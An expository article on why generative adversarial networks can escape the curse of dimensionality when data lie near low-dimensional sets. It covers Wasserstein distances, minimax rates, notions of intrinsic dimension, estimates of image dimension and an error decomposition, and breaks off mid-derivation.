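# Why generative adversarial networks can escape the curse of dimensionality when data lie near low-dimensional sets

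## GANs as estimators of a distribution, and the curse of dimensionality

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that produces new data, most often images, resembling existing data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. The generator turns random noise into artificial data points, and the discriminator gives every data point a score. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to make the scores of real and artificial points as different as possible, while adjusting the generator's weights to shrink that difference.

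Statisticians treat a GAN as an estimator, a procedure that takes samples from an unknown probability distribution and returns an approximation to it. Such estimation suffers from the curse of dimensionality, Richard Bellman's term for the way some problems become exponentially harder as the number of coordinates grows. A small colour photograph has thousands of coordinates, one for each pixel and colour, and according to classical theory, learning a distribution over such photographs would take far more samples than any data set contains. Yet GANs learned to generate recognisable images from tens of thousands of examples. The common explanation is that images depend on relatively few underlying parameters, and that a GAN's error shrinks at a rate set by that smaller number.

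### Training as estimation

Suppose n data points X_1, ..., X_n are independent draws from an unknown distribution μ, and each is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1. D is the ambient dimension. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 60,000 and D is 784, one number for each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey-scale image.

The generator g takes as input a noise vector Z with l coordinates, where l is the latent dimension. Z is drawn from a distribution ν that is easy to sample, such as the uniform distribution. The distribution of the output g(Z) is called the push-forward of ν under g. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and g(z) = z², the push-forward has half its mass below 1/4, because z² is less than 1/4 exactly when z is less than 1/2. A generator defines a distribution without any formula for the probability of a given image.

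In the original GAN the discriminator f outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that its input is real. Training raises the average of log f(X) over real data plus the average of log(1 − f(g(Z))) over artificial data by changing f, and lowers it by changing g. Most of the theory concerns a simpler objective without the logarithms:

min over g, max over f, of (1/n) Σ f(X_i) − E f(g(Z)).

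Here E is the average over the noise. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, trained networks on this objective by updating the discriminator five times for each generator update. For each discriminator update, they drew 64 data points and 64 noise vectors and adjusted the discriminator's weights to widen the gap between the two average scores. They then adjusted the generator's weights to narrow the gap. To stop the discriminator from widening the gap just by scaling up its scores, they clipped each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the original discriminator as a binary classifier and the one in a Wasserstein GAN as performing a regression whose target is a distance.

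That distance belongs to a family known as integral probability metrics (IPMs). Choose a class F of test functions. The IPM between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in average value that any function in F shows between them:

d_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of E_P f − E_Q f.

(Strictly, this is a supremum, and F should contain −f whenever it contains f.) The IPM depends heavily on the choice of F. Let P be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let Q put all its mass at 0. If F contains only straight lines of slope at most 1, the IPM is zero because both distributions have mean 0. Adding |x| to F raises the IPM to 1/2, the average of |x| under P.

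The empirical distribution μ̂_n lets us write GAN training as an estimation problem. It puts weight 1/n on each training sample, so for the three samples 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it gives each number probability 1/3. The first term of the objective above is the average of f under μ̂_n. The inner maximum is therefore the IPM between μ̂_n and the push-forward of the noise, with the discriminator networks as test functions. Training selects the distribution closest to μ̂_n in this IPM from all those the generator network can produce. Chen, Liao and colleagues start from this formulation in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation* (2020), as do most later theorists.

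The quantity of interest is the distance from the selected distribution to μ itself. Training has no access to μ, and a generator that perfectly matched μ̂_n, the empirical distribution of the n samples, would still be as far from μ as μ̂_n is. A theory of GANs must therefore start with how far μ̂_n is from μ, in a distance suited to images.

### Why the Wasserstein distance suits thin sets

The usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, which is the IPM whose test functions have slope at most 1 everywhere. Equivalently, it is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is also called the earth mover's distance. In the example above, mass spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 moves an average distance of 1/2 to reach the point 0, the same value that the test function |x| gave.

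*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives a simple recipe for piles of earth in a row. Moving along the row, we carry each surplus or deficit to the next pile and add up the sizes of the amounts carried. Suppose three neighbouring piles hold 2, 1 and 1 shovelfuls, and the target is 1, 1 and 2. We carry one surplus shovelful across two gaps, so the total is 2. Dividing by the four shovelfuls present gives a W1 of 1/2.

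Older measures of discrepancy compare densities (probability per unit of volume). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of two densities. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their even mixture. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Goodfellow recounts in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that when the discriminator is optimal, lowering the original GAN objective amounts to lowering the JS divergence between data and model.

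Arjovsky and colleagues used two line segments in the plane to show how these measures fail on thin sets. The data are uniformly distributed on a vertical segment of length 1 at horizontal position 0. The generator produces the same segment at position θ, its only adjustable parameter. For every θ other than 0, the segments do not touch, so the total variation distance is 1, the KL divergence is infinite and the JS divergence is log 2. These values stay the same as θ goes from 1 to 0.001, so they provide no gradient for moving θ toward 0. W1 equals |θ|, because the optimal transport plan moves every point sideways by that distance, so it falls steadily as the segments approach each other.

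The example is realistic, because two low-dimensional surfaces placed at random in a high-dimensional space overlap in a negligible part of either, if they meet at all. An older remedy was to add random noise to the model's output so that it has a density, but Arjovsky and colleagues pointed to image models for which the best amount of noise was about 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which visibly blurs the picture. W1 is also preferable because the empirical distribution converges in W1 to the distribution the data came from as n grows, whereas its total variation distance from any distribution with a density is always 1, since it sits on finitely many points.

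Theorists often replace the slope condition with a smoothness condition on the test functions. Write the smoothness as β = s + r, where s is a whole number and r is above 0 and at most 1. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) defines the Hölder class of smoothness β as the functions whose values and derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size, and whose derivatives of order s differ between any two points x and y by at most |x − y|^r. On the interval from 0 to 1, √x belongs to the class with β = 1/2, |x − 1/2| to the class with β = 1, and x²/2 to the class with β = 2. The function |x − 1/2| belongs to no class with β above 1 because its derivative jumps at the corner. A larger β means smoother test functions, which are less sensitive to fine detail and make estimation easier. With β = 1, the resulting IPM is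 nearly W1, which on the unit cube is at least as large as the IPM and at most √D times as large.

### The curse in numbers

A convergence rate describes how fast the expected error falls as n grows, ignoring constant factors. The average of n draws of a single number differs from the true mean by order n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the data halves the error. In one dimension, W1 between the empirical and true distributions also falls at this rate.

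In many dimensions it falls much more slowly, because the samples leave most of the space empty. If we divide the unit cube into cells of side 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two, 1,000 in three and 10^D in D. Since n samples can occupy at most n cells, nearly all cells are empty when D is large, and mass that belongs in an empty cell has to move to a sample in another cell.

A small change makes the argument exact for the uniform distribution. Cells of side h centred on the n samples cover a volume of at most n·h^D, which equals 1/2 when h = (2n)^(−1/D). With this h, at least half of the true mass lies outside every cell, more than h/2 from the nearest sample. W1 is therefore at least h/4, which is of order n^(−1/D), wherever the samples lie.

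For every distribution that has a density on D-dimensional space, the expected W1 error of the empirical distribution is at least of order n^(−1/D). When D exceeds 2 and the distribution is confined to a bounded region, the error is also at most of that order. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace this result to Richard Dudley's work of the 1960s.

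To determine whether any estimator can do better than the raw sample, one needs the minimax rate. This is the rate at which the largest expected error over a stated class of distributions shrinks with the sample size n, for the estimator that makes this error smallest. The simplest example is a coin that shows 0 or 1. In n tosses the share of ones fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), so no estimator can reliably tell a fair coin from one whose probability of showing 1 differs from 1/2 by that much. The W1 distance between the two coins is also 1/(2√n), so no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

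Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, extended this reasoning to all distributions on the unit cube. Their bound comes from placing k points as far apart as possible, at distances of about k^(−1/D), and giving them nearly equal weights. The data determine each weight only up to a relative error of about √(k/n), so roughly that share of the mass ends up at the wrong point and must move about k^(−1/D) to reach the right one. The resulting error is about k^(−1/D)·√(k/n), which is of order n^(−1/2) when k = 2 and n^(−1/D) when k = n. The minimax rate is the larger of these, which is n^(−1/2) in one dimension and n^(−1/D) in three or more. In two dimensions, their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. The empirical distribution already reaches these rates, and without further assumptions on the data, no GAN can improve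 on them by more than a constant factor.

If the error shrinks as n^(−1/D), halving it takes 2^D times as many samples. For MNIST, where D = 784, that is 2^784, or about 10^236, times as many. The factor n^(−1/D) is 1 for a single sample and still 0.986 for all 60,000 training images.

Dahal, Havrilla and colleagues (2023), in *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds*, make the same point with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Each pixel has three colour values, so D is 3,072. An accuracy of ε takes about ε^(−D) samples, so an accuracy of 0.1 would take about 10^3072. GANs had already succeeded with tens of thousands of samples. The calculation is rough because it leaves out constants and depends on the units of ε, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the number down that far. Even at ε = 0.9, the formula gives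 more than 10^140 samples.

Early guarantees for GANs had the same dependence on D. Chen and colleagues assumed that the data fill a bounded convex region and have a smooth density that stays above some positive constant. They proved that a GAN with suitably chosen networks has an expected error of order n^(−β/(2β + D)), up to logarithmic factors, when the error is measured with Hölder test functions of smoothness β. For β = 1, which corresponds to W1, the rate is n^(−1/(2 + D)), or n^(−1/786) for MNIST. This was the first such theorem for GANs and smooth densities, and it established that the method converges to the right distribution. The theorem does little to explain why GANs work on images, because the rate is so slow and because data on a thin set have no density of the kind it assumes. Huang and colleagues have since improved the rate to n^(−β/D) for large D and removed the requirement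 of a density. Faster rates are possible when the density is smooth, but D remains in the exponent.

### The argument for an escape

All of these lower bounds concern broad classes of distributions. Singh and Póczos concluded from their slow rates that the distributions represented by successful image models must form a far smaller class than the set of all distributions, and they called for assumptions that would identify this class. The leading candidate is that the data have low intrinsic dimension d, the number of parameters needed to describe them locally. The hope is to replace D with d in the classical rates. Dahal and colleagues obtained a W1 error of order n^(−1/(d+δ)), for any δ above zero, when the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) treats rates of this type for Wasserstein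 GANs as established background.

Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, count a method as escaping the curse of dimensionality if the exponent of n in its error rate does not depend on D. Under this definition, the constant in front of the rate and the size of the networks may still depend on D.

The explanation of GANs' success by low dimension needs four claims to hold together:

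1. Images have low intrinsic dimension. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but changes in position, rotation, lighting and the like account for most of the ways in which it can differ from similar photographs.
2. For data of this kind the sampling error, the distance between the empirical distribution and the true one, falls at a rate set by d instead of D.
3. Networks of feasible size can serve as generator and discriminator. Some generator must come close to the target distribution, and the discriminators must come close to the test functions that define the distance.
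4. Training finds such networks, or at least a pair whose objective value is near the best possible.

Huang and colleagues bound the distance between the generated distribution and μ by a sum of four terms: the sampling error, the distance from the empirical distribution to the best available generator, twice the error that discriminator networks make in approximating the test functions, and the optimisation error that remains after training. If the data have low intrinsic dimension, the sampling error and the networks needed to control the two approximation terms might be small enough for real data sets.

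## What it means for images to have few dimensions

A classic test set for algorithms that search for low-dimensional structure contains pictures of a single face. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, so D is 4,096. The pictures differ only in how far the face turns left or right, how far it tilts up or down, and the direction of the light, so three numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values. A small turn of the head changes thousands of pixels at once, but only in ways the shape of the face allows. The pictures therefore form a three-dimensional sheet inside a 4,096-dimensional space. We can tell that the sheet is curved because averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that doesn't match the face from any angle.

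According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images in general lie on or near a low-dimensional set. The hypothesis doesn't define "dimension" for images that weren't generated from a few known numbers. Theorems about GANs use several definitions, and theorems with less restrictive definitions apply to more kinds of data.

### Smooth maps and manifolds

In the simplest definition, which follows the example of the face, a set has dimension at most d if it is the image of the d-dimensional unit cube under a smooth map. Smooth means at least that the distance between two outputs never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs (the Lipschitz condition). Continuity alone would be too weak, because a continuous curve can fill a whole square. Chakraborty and Bartlett assume this kind of structure in their main theorem on GANs, where some smooth generator turns the noise exactly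 into the data distribution. The dimension of the data is then at most l, the number of noise coordinates, since a smooth map can reduce dimension but cannot increase it.

This definition allows sets that cross themselves, such as a figure of eight. It excludes data in separate pieces, because a continuous map sends a connected cube to a connected set. Requiring the map to be reversible excludes much more. For bidirectional GANs, which learn a map from images back to noise alongside the generator, Chakraborty and Bartlett prove that their assumptions force the data and the noise to have the same topological shape. For example, data on the surface of a sphere do not qualify if the noise fills a square.

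Each small region of a d-dimensional manifold has its own smooth and reversible map, or chart, to a piece of d-dimensional space, so no single map has to cover the whole manifold. For example, two overlapping charts can cover the surface of a globe, which one chart cannot do without a tear. A manifold may also consist of several pieces, provided that they all have the same dimension.

Theorems usually assume that the manifold doesn't bend too sharply. The reach of a set is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has only one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 2 has reach 2, because the centre is equally far from all its points. Two parallel lines 0.2 apart have reach 0.1, because a point midway between them has a nearest point on each. A sharp corner or a crossing makes the reach zero. At distances well below the reach, the manifold is nearly flat and no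 other part of it comes close.

In *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, Genans and Wintenberger (2026) make the typical assumptions that the data lie on a bounded manifold with positive reach and that their density on it stays between two positive constants. Dahal and colleagues made comparable assumptions for the GAN rate described earlier. Chakraborty and Bartlett object that such assumptions are very strong and may fail in practice. No one can check the reach of the set of all photographs, and some photographs are far rarer than others.

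### Counting balls

A more general approach drops the maps and counts. The covering number N(ε) of a set is the least number of balls of radius ε that cover it. Halving ε roughly doubles the covering number of a line segment, quadruples that of a square and multiplies that of a d-dimensional cube by 2^d. The Minkowski dimension is the exponent in this growth:

dim_M = limsup, as ε → 0, of log N(ε) / log(1/ε).

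The limsup is the largest value to which the ratio keeps returning, and it equals the limit if there is one. For a smooth d-dimensional manifold, N(ε) is of order ε^(−d), so the Minkowski dimension is d. The definition also applies to rough sets. For example, the Cantor set is what remains of a segment of length 1 after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece, without end. After j rounds, 2^j intervals of length 3^(−j) are left, so the set's dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

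The Minkowski dimension can handle sets with corners, crossings and separate pieces. If a set consists of a curve and a solid ball, covering it takes about 1/ε balls of radius ε for the curve and 1/ε³ for the solid ball. The second number dominates as ε shrinks, so the set has dimension 3. In general, the dimension of a union of finitely many sets is the largest of their dimensions. Huang and colleagues used the Minkowski dimension to extend GAN theory to low-dimensional data because it can handle such sets.

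Its weakness is that it depends only on the support of the distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all the probability, so a region with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one where most of the data lie.

### When support and mass disagree

The remedy, which goes back to Richard Dudley in 1969, is to leave a little probability uncovered. Let N(ε, τ) be the least number of balls of radius ε that cover a set of probability at least 1 − τ. Dudley's entropic dimension lets the uncovered share τ shrink along with the balls:

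limsup, as ε → 0, of log N(ε, ε) / log(1/ε).

The upper Wasserstein dimension of Weed and Bach permits a smaller share. For test functions of smoothness β, Chakraborty and Bartlett write it as

d*_β = inf { s > 2β : limsup, as ε → 0, of log N(ε, ε^(sβ/(s − 2β))) / log(1/ε) ≤ s }.

For W1, β is 1 and the uncovered share is ε^(s/(s − 2)), which is about ε^1.17 for s = 14. The resulting dimension is never below 2, even for data on a curve, because W1 errors generally shrink no faster than n^(−1/2), however simple the data.

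One of Chakraborty and Bartlett's examples distinguishes the three dimensions. It assigns probability 2^(−k) to each whole number k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The support has infinitely many points, spaced 1 apart. A small ball can cover only one of them, so N(ε) and the Minkowski dimension are both infinite.

For the entropic dimension, we may leave out the numbers above K once their total probability, 2^(−K), is at most ε, so K only has to be log2(1/ε), rounded up. That means 10 balls for ε = 0.001, 20 for ε = 10^(−6) and 40 for ε = 10^(−12). The ratio log K / log(1/ε) is 0.33, 0.22 and 0.13 in these cases and tends to 0, so the entropic dimension is 0. For the upper Wasserstein dimension, K is larger by the constant factor s/(s − 2), which does not change the limit. Every s above 2 qualifies, so the W1 dimension is 2.

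The same thing can happen inside the unit cube, so it can happen even with bounded pixel values. Consider the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, covered by balls of radius ε. Neighbouring points 1/k and 1/(k + 1) are about 1/k² apart, so roughly the first ε^(−1/2) points need a ball each. The rest lie between 0 and about ε^(1/2), and roughly another ε^(−1/2) balls cover them, so the set has Minkowski dimension 1/2. Now draw each of D coordinates independently from these points, giving 1/k the probability 2^(−k). The Minkowski dimension becomes D/2, or 392 for D = 784, while the upper Wasserstein dimension for W1 is still 2.

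The following table compares the definitions on four distributions.

| Distribution | Image of one cube under a smooth map? | Manifold with positive reach? | Minkowski dimension | Upper Wasserstein dimension for W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a sphere's surface | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform on a figure of eight | Yes | No, it crosses itself | 1 | 2 |
| Half on a curve, half in a separate solid ball | No, it has two pieces | No, the dimensions differ | 3 | 3 |
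| 784 independent coordinates 1/k with weights 2^(−k) | No | No | 392 | 2 |

The entropic and Wasserstein dimensions discount probability that thins out quickly, but not a fixed fraction of bad data. Suppose 1 per cent of a data set were random static spread evenly over the whole cube. As ε goes to 0, the share that may stay uncovered falls below 1 per cent, so the static has to be covered too, and all three dimensions equal D.

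### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Whether images have low dimension by any of these definitions is an empirical question. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the usual arguments that they do. Drawing pixel values at random would almost never produce a photograph, so photographs fill a negligible part of the cube. A slightly deformed photograph is still a photograph, so the set of photographs is somewhat smooth. Low dimension would also explain why generative models succeed with so few samples.

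These arguments are not conclusive. A set can have negligible volume without having low dimension. In 784 dimensions, a cube of side 1/2 fills only 2^(−784) of the unit cube, but its dimension is still 784. The argument from success is circular if low dimension is also used to explain that success, so independent support has to come from measuring the dimension of image data.

Most estimators use the distances between neighbouring data points. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced one called TwoNN that needs only two neighbours:

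1. For each image, find the distances r1 and r2 to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the data set, and compute the ratio r2/r1.
2. Sort the ratios. For each ratio x, record the share F(x) of images whose ratio is at most x.
3. Plot −log(1 − F(x)) against log x and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

To see why this works, suppose the density is nearly constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2. A ball of radius r2/x has x^(−d) times the volume, so the probability that r2/r1 exceeds x is x^(−d). Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F(x)) = d log x, a line with slope d. The density cancels out, which helps because it varies from place to place.

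The median ratio is 2^(1/3), or 1.26, in three dimensions, 1.05 in 14 dimensions and 1.007 in 100 dimensions, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences between distances. Facco and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube, with opposite faces joined so that the cube had no edges, and obtained 14.09. A few very large ratios can distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05. It rose to 22.16 after they discarded the largest 10% of the ratios, which they adopted as their standard procedure.

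An older method, the maximum likelihood estimator of Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses each image's k nearest neighbours. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. By the same reasoning about volumes, the average of log(T_k/T_j) over the k − 1 nearer neighbours has expected value 1/d. Averaging this over all images and inverting the result gives an estimate of d. For instance, an average of 0.07 gives 1/0.07, or about 14.

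### Estimates for image data

Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 3.5 for the pictures of the face, close to the accepted value of 3. They also analysed 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes to see whether it was stable. Neighbouring images are farther apart in a smaller subset, so the estimate measures dimension at a coarser scale. It levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images, in line with earlier estimates between 12 and 14. The value d = 14 for MNIST comes from rounding 13.4 up to the top of that earlier range. The estimate was higher with all 1,032 images, which Facco and colleagues attributed to noise.

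Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum likelihood estimator to seven image collections. Four of them show the range:

| Data set | Ambient dimension D | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
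| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

The choice of k changes the estimates by up to a factor of two, but even the largest is a tiny fraction of D. Pope and colleagues also checked that the estimate responds to known changes by applying up to four kinds of transformation (scaling, translation, rotation and shearing) to a collection of printed characters. With k = 5, the estimate rose from 3.2 with no transformations to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as they added them.

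For their main check, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images from a noise vector with 128 coordinates. They fixed most of the coordinates at zero and let the rest vary, which produced realistic pictures whose dimension could not exceed the number of free coordinates. With 10 free coordinates, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10 as the number of pictures grew. The estimates for some other subjects, such as coffee, stayed lower. In those cases the generator may have flattened some directions, which would lower the true dimension.

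Other estimators gave very different values. On CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood with k = 5 gave 21, while TwoNN gave 11, a method based on distances along a neighbour graph gave 7, and GeoMLE, a variant of maximum likelihood that corrects for curvature, gave 96. TwoNN even gave a higher dimension for MNIST (15) than for the photographs of CIFAR-100 (9). Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because the other methods were less accurate on the basenji pictures. All the estimates are far below D, but they differ too much to establish the dimension of these images.

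### Bias at high dimension

Nearest-neighbour estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high. In Pope and colleagues' tests on 10,000 generated basenji pictures with k = 20, the estimates were 11.8, 19.0 and 27.9 for 8, 16 and 32 free coordinates, then 31.9 and 31.3 for 64 and 128. The estimates could have levelled off because the generator collapsed some of the coordinates, but that would not explain the result of another experiment, in which Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10. When the noise had 2,560 independent directions, the data had at least that many dimensions, but the estimate with k = 5 was 197.

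These estimates fall short because neighbours in high dimensions are far apart. Ignoring constants, the distance between nearest neighbours among 10,000 points in a 64-dimensional unit cube is 10,000^(−1/64), or 0.87. The estimators rely on constant density within a ball around each point, but at such distances the density varies and the balls extend past the edges of the data. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) showed in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension for both TwoNN and maximum likelihood.

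Schulte and Rügamer found that in the hidden layers of neural networks, the estimates fail even as a relative measure of dimension, although they are often defended as valid lower bounds that can still be compared. Nearest-neighbour estimators are meant to measure the pointwise dimension, which is the exponent d when the probability of a ball of radius r shrinks like r^d for small r. Schulte and Rügamer proved that no Lipschitz map can increase this dimension. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, so the true dimension cannot rise from one such layer to the next. Published estimates, however, usually rise through the early layers.

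Their result concerns hidden layers, but it has a consequence for pixels. If the estimates are lower bounds, the highest estimate from any layer is also a lower bound on the dimension of the input images, so the estimates from pixels must be too low. This could happen if images vary slightly in many directions that hardly affect pixel distances. A layer that stretches those directions raises the estimate without adding any dimension.

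How much this matters depends on the data set. In the basenji test, estimates near 13 occurred only when the pictures had few free coordinates, so a value near 14 is a plausible count of MNIST's main directions of variation. ImageNet's 43 is less certain. The dimension d must also be small in absolute terms, not just much smaller than D. With n = 60,000, reducing the dimension from 784 to 100 would still leave n^(−1/d), the typical rate for the sampling error, at 0.90, compared with 0.46 for d = 14.

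### Dimension depends on scale

Strictly speaking, a set of digital images has Minkowski dimension 0. Each MNIST pixel takes one of 256 values, so there are finitely many possible images, and the covering number stops growing once ε is small enough. The limit ε → 0 therefore can't distinguish one image set from another, but we can measure an effective dimension, which describes how fast the covering number grows as ε shrinks over some range.

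This effective dimension can differ from the number of physical parameters. For example, when a white bar slides k whole pixels across a black row, k pixels turn white and k turn black, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √(2k). Halving the distance requires dividing the slide by four, so covering all the positions with balls of half the radius takes four times as many balls. At scales coarser than a pixel, the bar's sharp edges therefore make the images behave like a two-dimensional set, although a single number, the bar's position, describes each image. For slides of less than a pixel, the change in brightness is proportional to the slide, so the dimension is 1.

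Small variations raise the estimated dimension at fine scales. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat two-dimensional sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. From subsets of about 1,000 points, they estimated a dimension of 2. Neighbouring points were closer together in larger subsets, and the estimate rose once the distances between them approached the size of the noise. They recommend reporting the value at a plateau, where the estimate barely changes with the number of points.

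The limit can also be far lower than the effective dimension at a particular scale. The last distribution in the table of definitions has entropic dimension 0, but at ε = 0.001, covering 99.9 per cent of its probability takes more than 10^471 balls (with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate). About half the probability belongs to points that have a probability of at most 2^(−1568) each, and nearly all of these points need their own ball. The effective dimension at that scale is therefore at least 471/3 = 157. It approaches 0 only at scales far too fine for any data set to resolve.

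Genans and Wintenberger define dimension relative to scale. They call a distribution d-dimensional over a range of sample sizes if, throughout that range, the W1 error of the empirical distribution is of order n^(−1/d) and no distribution on n points achieves a better order. They estimate d by measuring the relevant error directly. They average the distance from each of many fresh points to the nearest of n sample points, then repeat this with a larger number of sample points, ηn. The estimate of d is log η divided by the drop in the logarithm of the average distance. If d is 10, for example, going from 2,000 to 3,000 sample points reduces the average distance by about 4 per cent.

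This gives a reply to the objection from scale. A data set of n images cannot reveal structure much finer than the distance between neighbours, and the sampling error for those n images depends on structure at that scale and coarser. For 60,000 points in 14 dimensions, the distance is roughly 0.46 of the width of the data. An effective dimension of 14 down to that scale is all the argument needs for MNIST as it stands. The price is that the value may not carry over to a much larger collection, whose closer neighbours would bring finer variation into play. (The theory has a separate treatment for noise around a low-dimensional set.)

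### Classes of different dimension

A handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, because it has two loops that can change in size and shape, while a 1 is little more than a stroke. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that such differences make a single manifold, with the same dimension throughout, the wrong model for images. They propose that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions, and that class labels roughly identify which manifold an image lies on. One can imagine gradually changing any 2 into any other 2 while it remains a 2, but changing a 2 into an 8 would produce shapes in between that are neither.

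To check whether the dimension varies, they applied the maximum likelihood estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they examined except SVHN, and were mostly consistent across values of k.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the images lie in separate pieces, using the fact that a continuous generator with connected noise cannot produce a disconnected set. They trained either one model on all the images or a separate model on each class, with the same total computation. The models were Wasserstein autoencoders, which also generate images by passing noise through a network. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from an image classifier; lower is better. On MNIST the FID was 19.1 for the single model and 13.5 for the separate ones. Because separate models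 have more weights in total, they also trained separate models on random groups of images, and these did worse than the single model, with an FID of 23.7. The order was the same on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the separate models did worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

The comparison with random groups suggests that the extra weights don't explain the improvement. But the test cannot distinguish separate pieces from pieces joined by thin regions of very low probability, because a single generator would struggle with both. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes may overlap, such as the 1s and 7s.

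Dimension is also hard to measure when it varies within a dataset. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all of BigGAN's noise coordinates free and another 64,000 with only one free. The estimated dimensions were 22 and 3 for the separate sets and 5 for the combined set. The estimator averages values of 1/d and then inverts the average, which gives 2/(1/22 + 1/3), or about 5, so the least variable images pull the result down. In a covering number, by contrast, the most variable part of the data dominates at fine scales.

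Genans and Wintenberger observed the same failure with a mixture of 80 per cent two-dimensional and 20 per cent ten-dimensional data. The standard estimators they tried missed the dimension of 10 that governs the W1 error, while their own method recovered it from a few thousand points. They illustrate the underlying behaviour with an equal mixture of a two-dimensional square and an eight-dimensional cube, which acts like a two-dimensional set when approximated roughly. A finer approximation has to fill in the cube, which makes it as difficult as approximating an eight-dimensional set.

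Data that lie on a union of manifolds with different dimensions can still be low-dimensional. The Minkowski and upper Wasserstein dimensions both apply to unions, and also to a case that Brown and colleagues leave open, in which the dimension changes within one connected piece. The appropriate d for a whole data set is that of its highest-dimensional part, provided that this part has enough probability to matter at the scale in question. The value of 14 for MNIST comes from the 2s alone, so it holds for all ten digits only if no other digit has a clearly higher dimension.

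## Why the sampling error follows the intrinsic dimension

GAN training compares generated data with n samples from μ, because μ itself is unknown. The trained generator's distribution can therefore differ from μ either because no available generator approximates μ well or because the samples misrepresent it. The triangle inequality separates these two errors, and only the second depends on n.

### Splitting the error

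Write P_g for the push-forward of the noise under a generator g, and ĝ for the generator that training selects. Suppose for now that training finds the exact minimum and that the discriminator can use every test function in a class F. The IPM d_F obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the length of a detour through a third. Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, use this twice:

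1. A detour through the empirical distribution gives d_F(P_ĝ, μ) ≤ d_F(P_ĝ, μ̂_n) + d_F(μ̂_n, μ).
2. Training selected ĝ because it is closest to the sample, so d_F(P_ĝ, μ̂_n) ≤ d_F(P_g, μ̂_n) for every available generator g.
3. A detour through μ gives d_F(P_g, μ̂_n) ≤ d_F(P_g, μ) + d_F(μ̂_n, μ).

Combining the steps, and taking for g the generator closest to μ, we get

d_F(P_ĝ, μ) ≤ min over g of d_F(P_g, μ) + 2 d_F(μ̂_n, μ).

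The minimum is the generator's approximation error, and d_F(μ̂_n, μ) is the sampling error. If the best available generator is within 0.05 of μ and the sample is within 0.1, the trained generator is within 0.25. The sampling error counts twice because measuring distance to the sample instead of μ can give a value that is too small for ĝ and too large for the best generator.

The bound can be loose. If the class contains only one generator, training returns that generator whatever the sample, yet the bound still includes twice the sampling error. Schreuder and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight for narrow classes of generators.

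A real discriminator is a network and can't produce every test function. Let H be the Hölder class that defines the error we care about, let F now be the set of discriminator networks, and let E be the largest gap between a function in H and the network nearest to it. Replacing a test function by its nearest network changes its average under each of the two distributions by at most E, so d_H(P, Q) ≤ d_F(P, Q) + 2E for any P and Q. With this inequality, Huang and colleagues derive the four-term bound described earlier:

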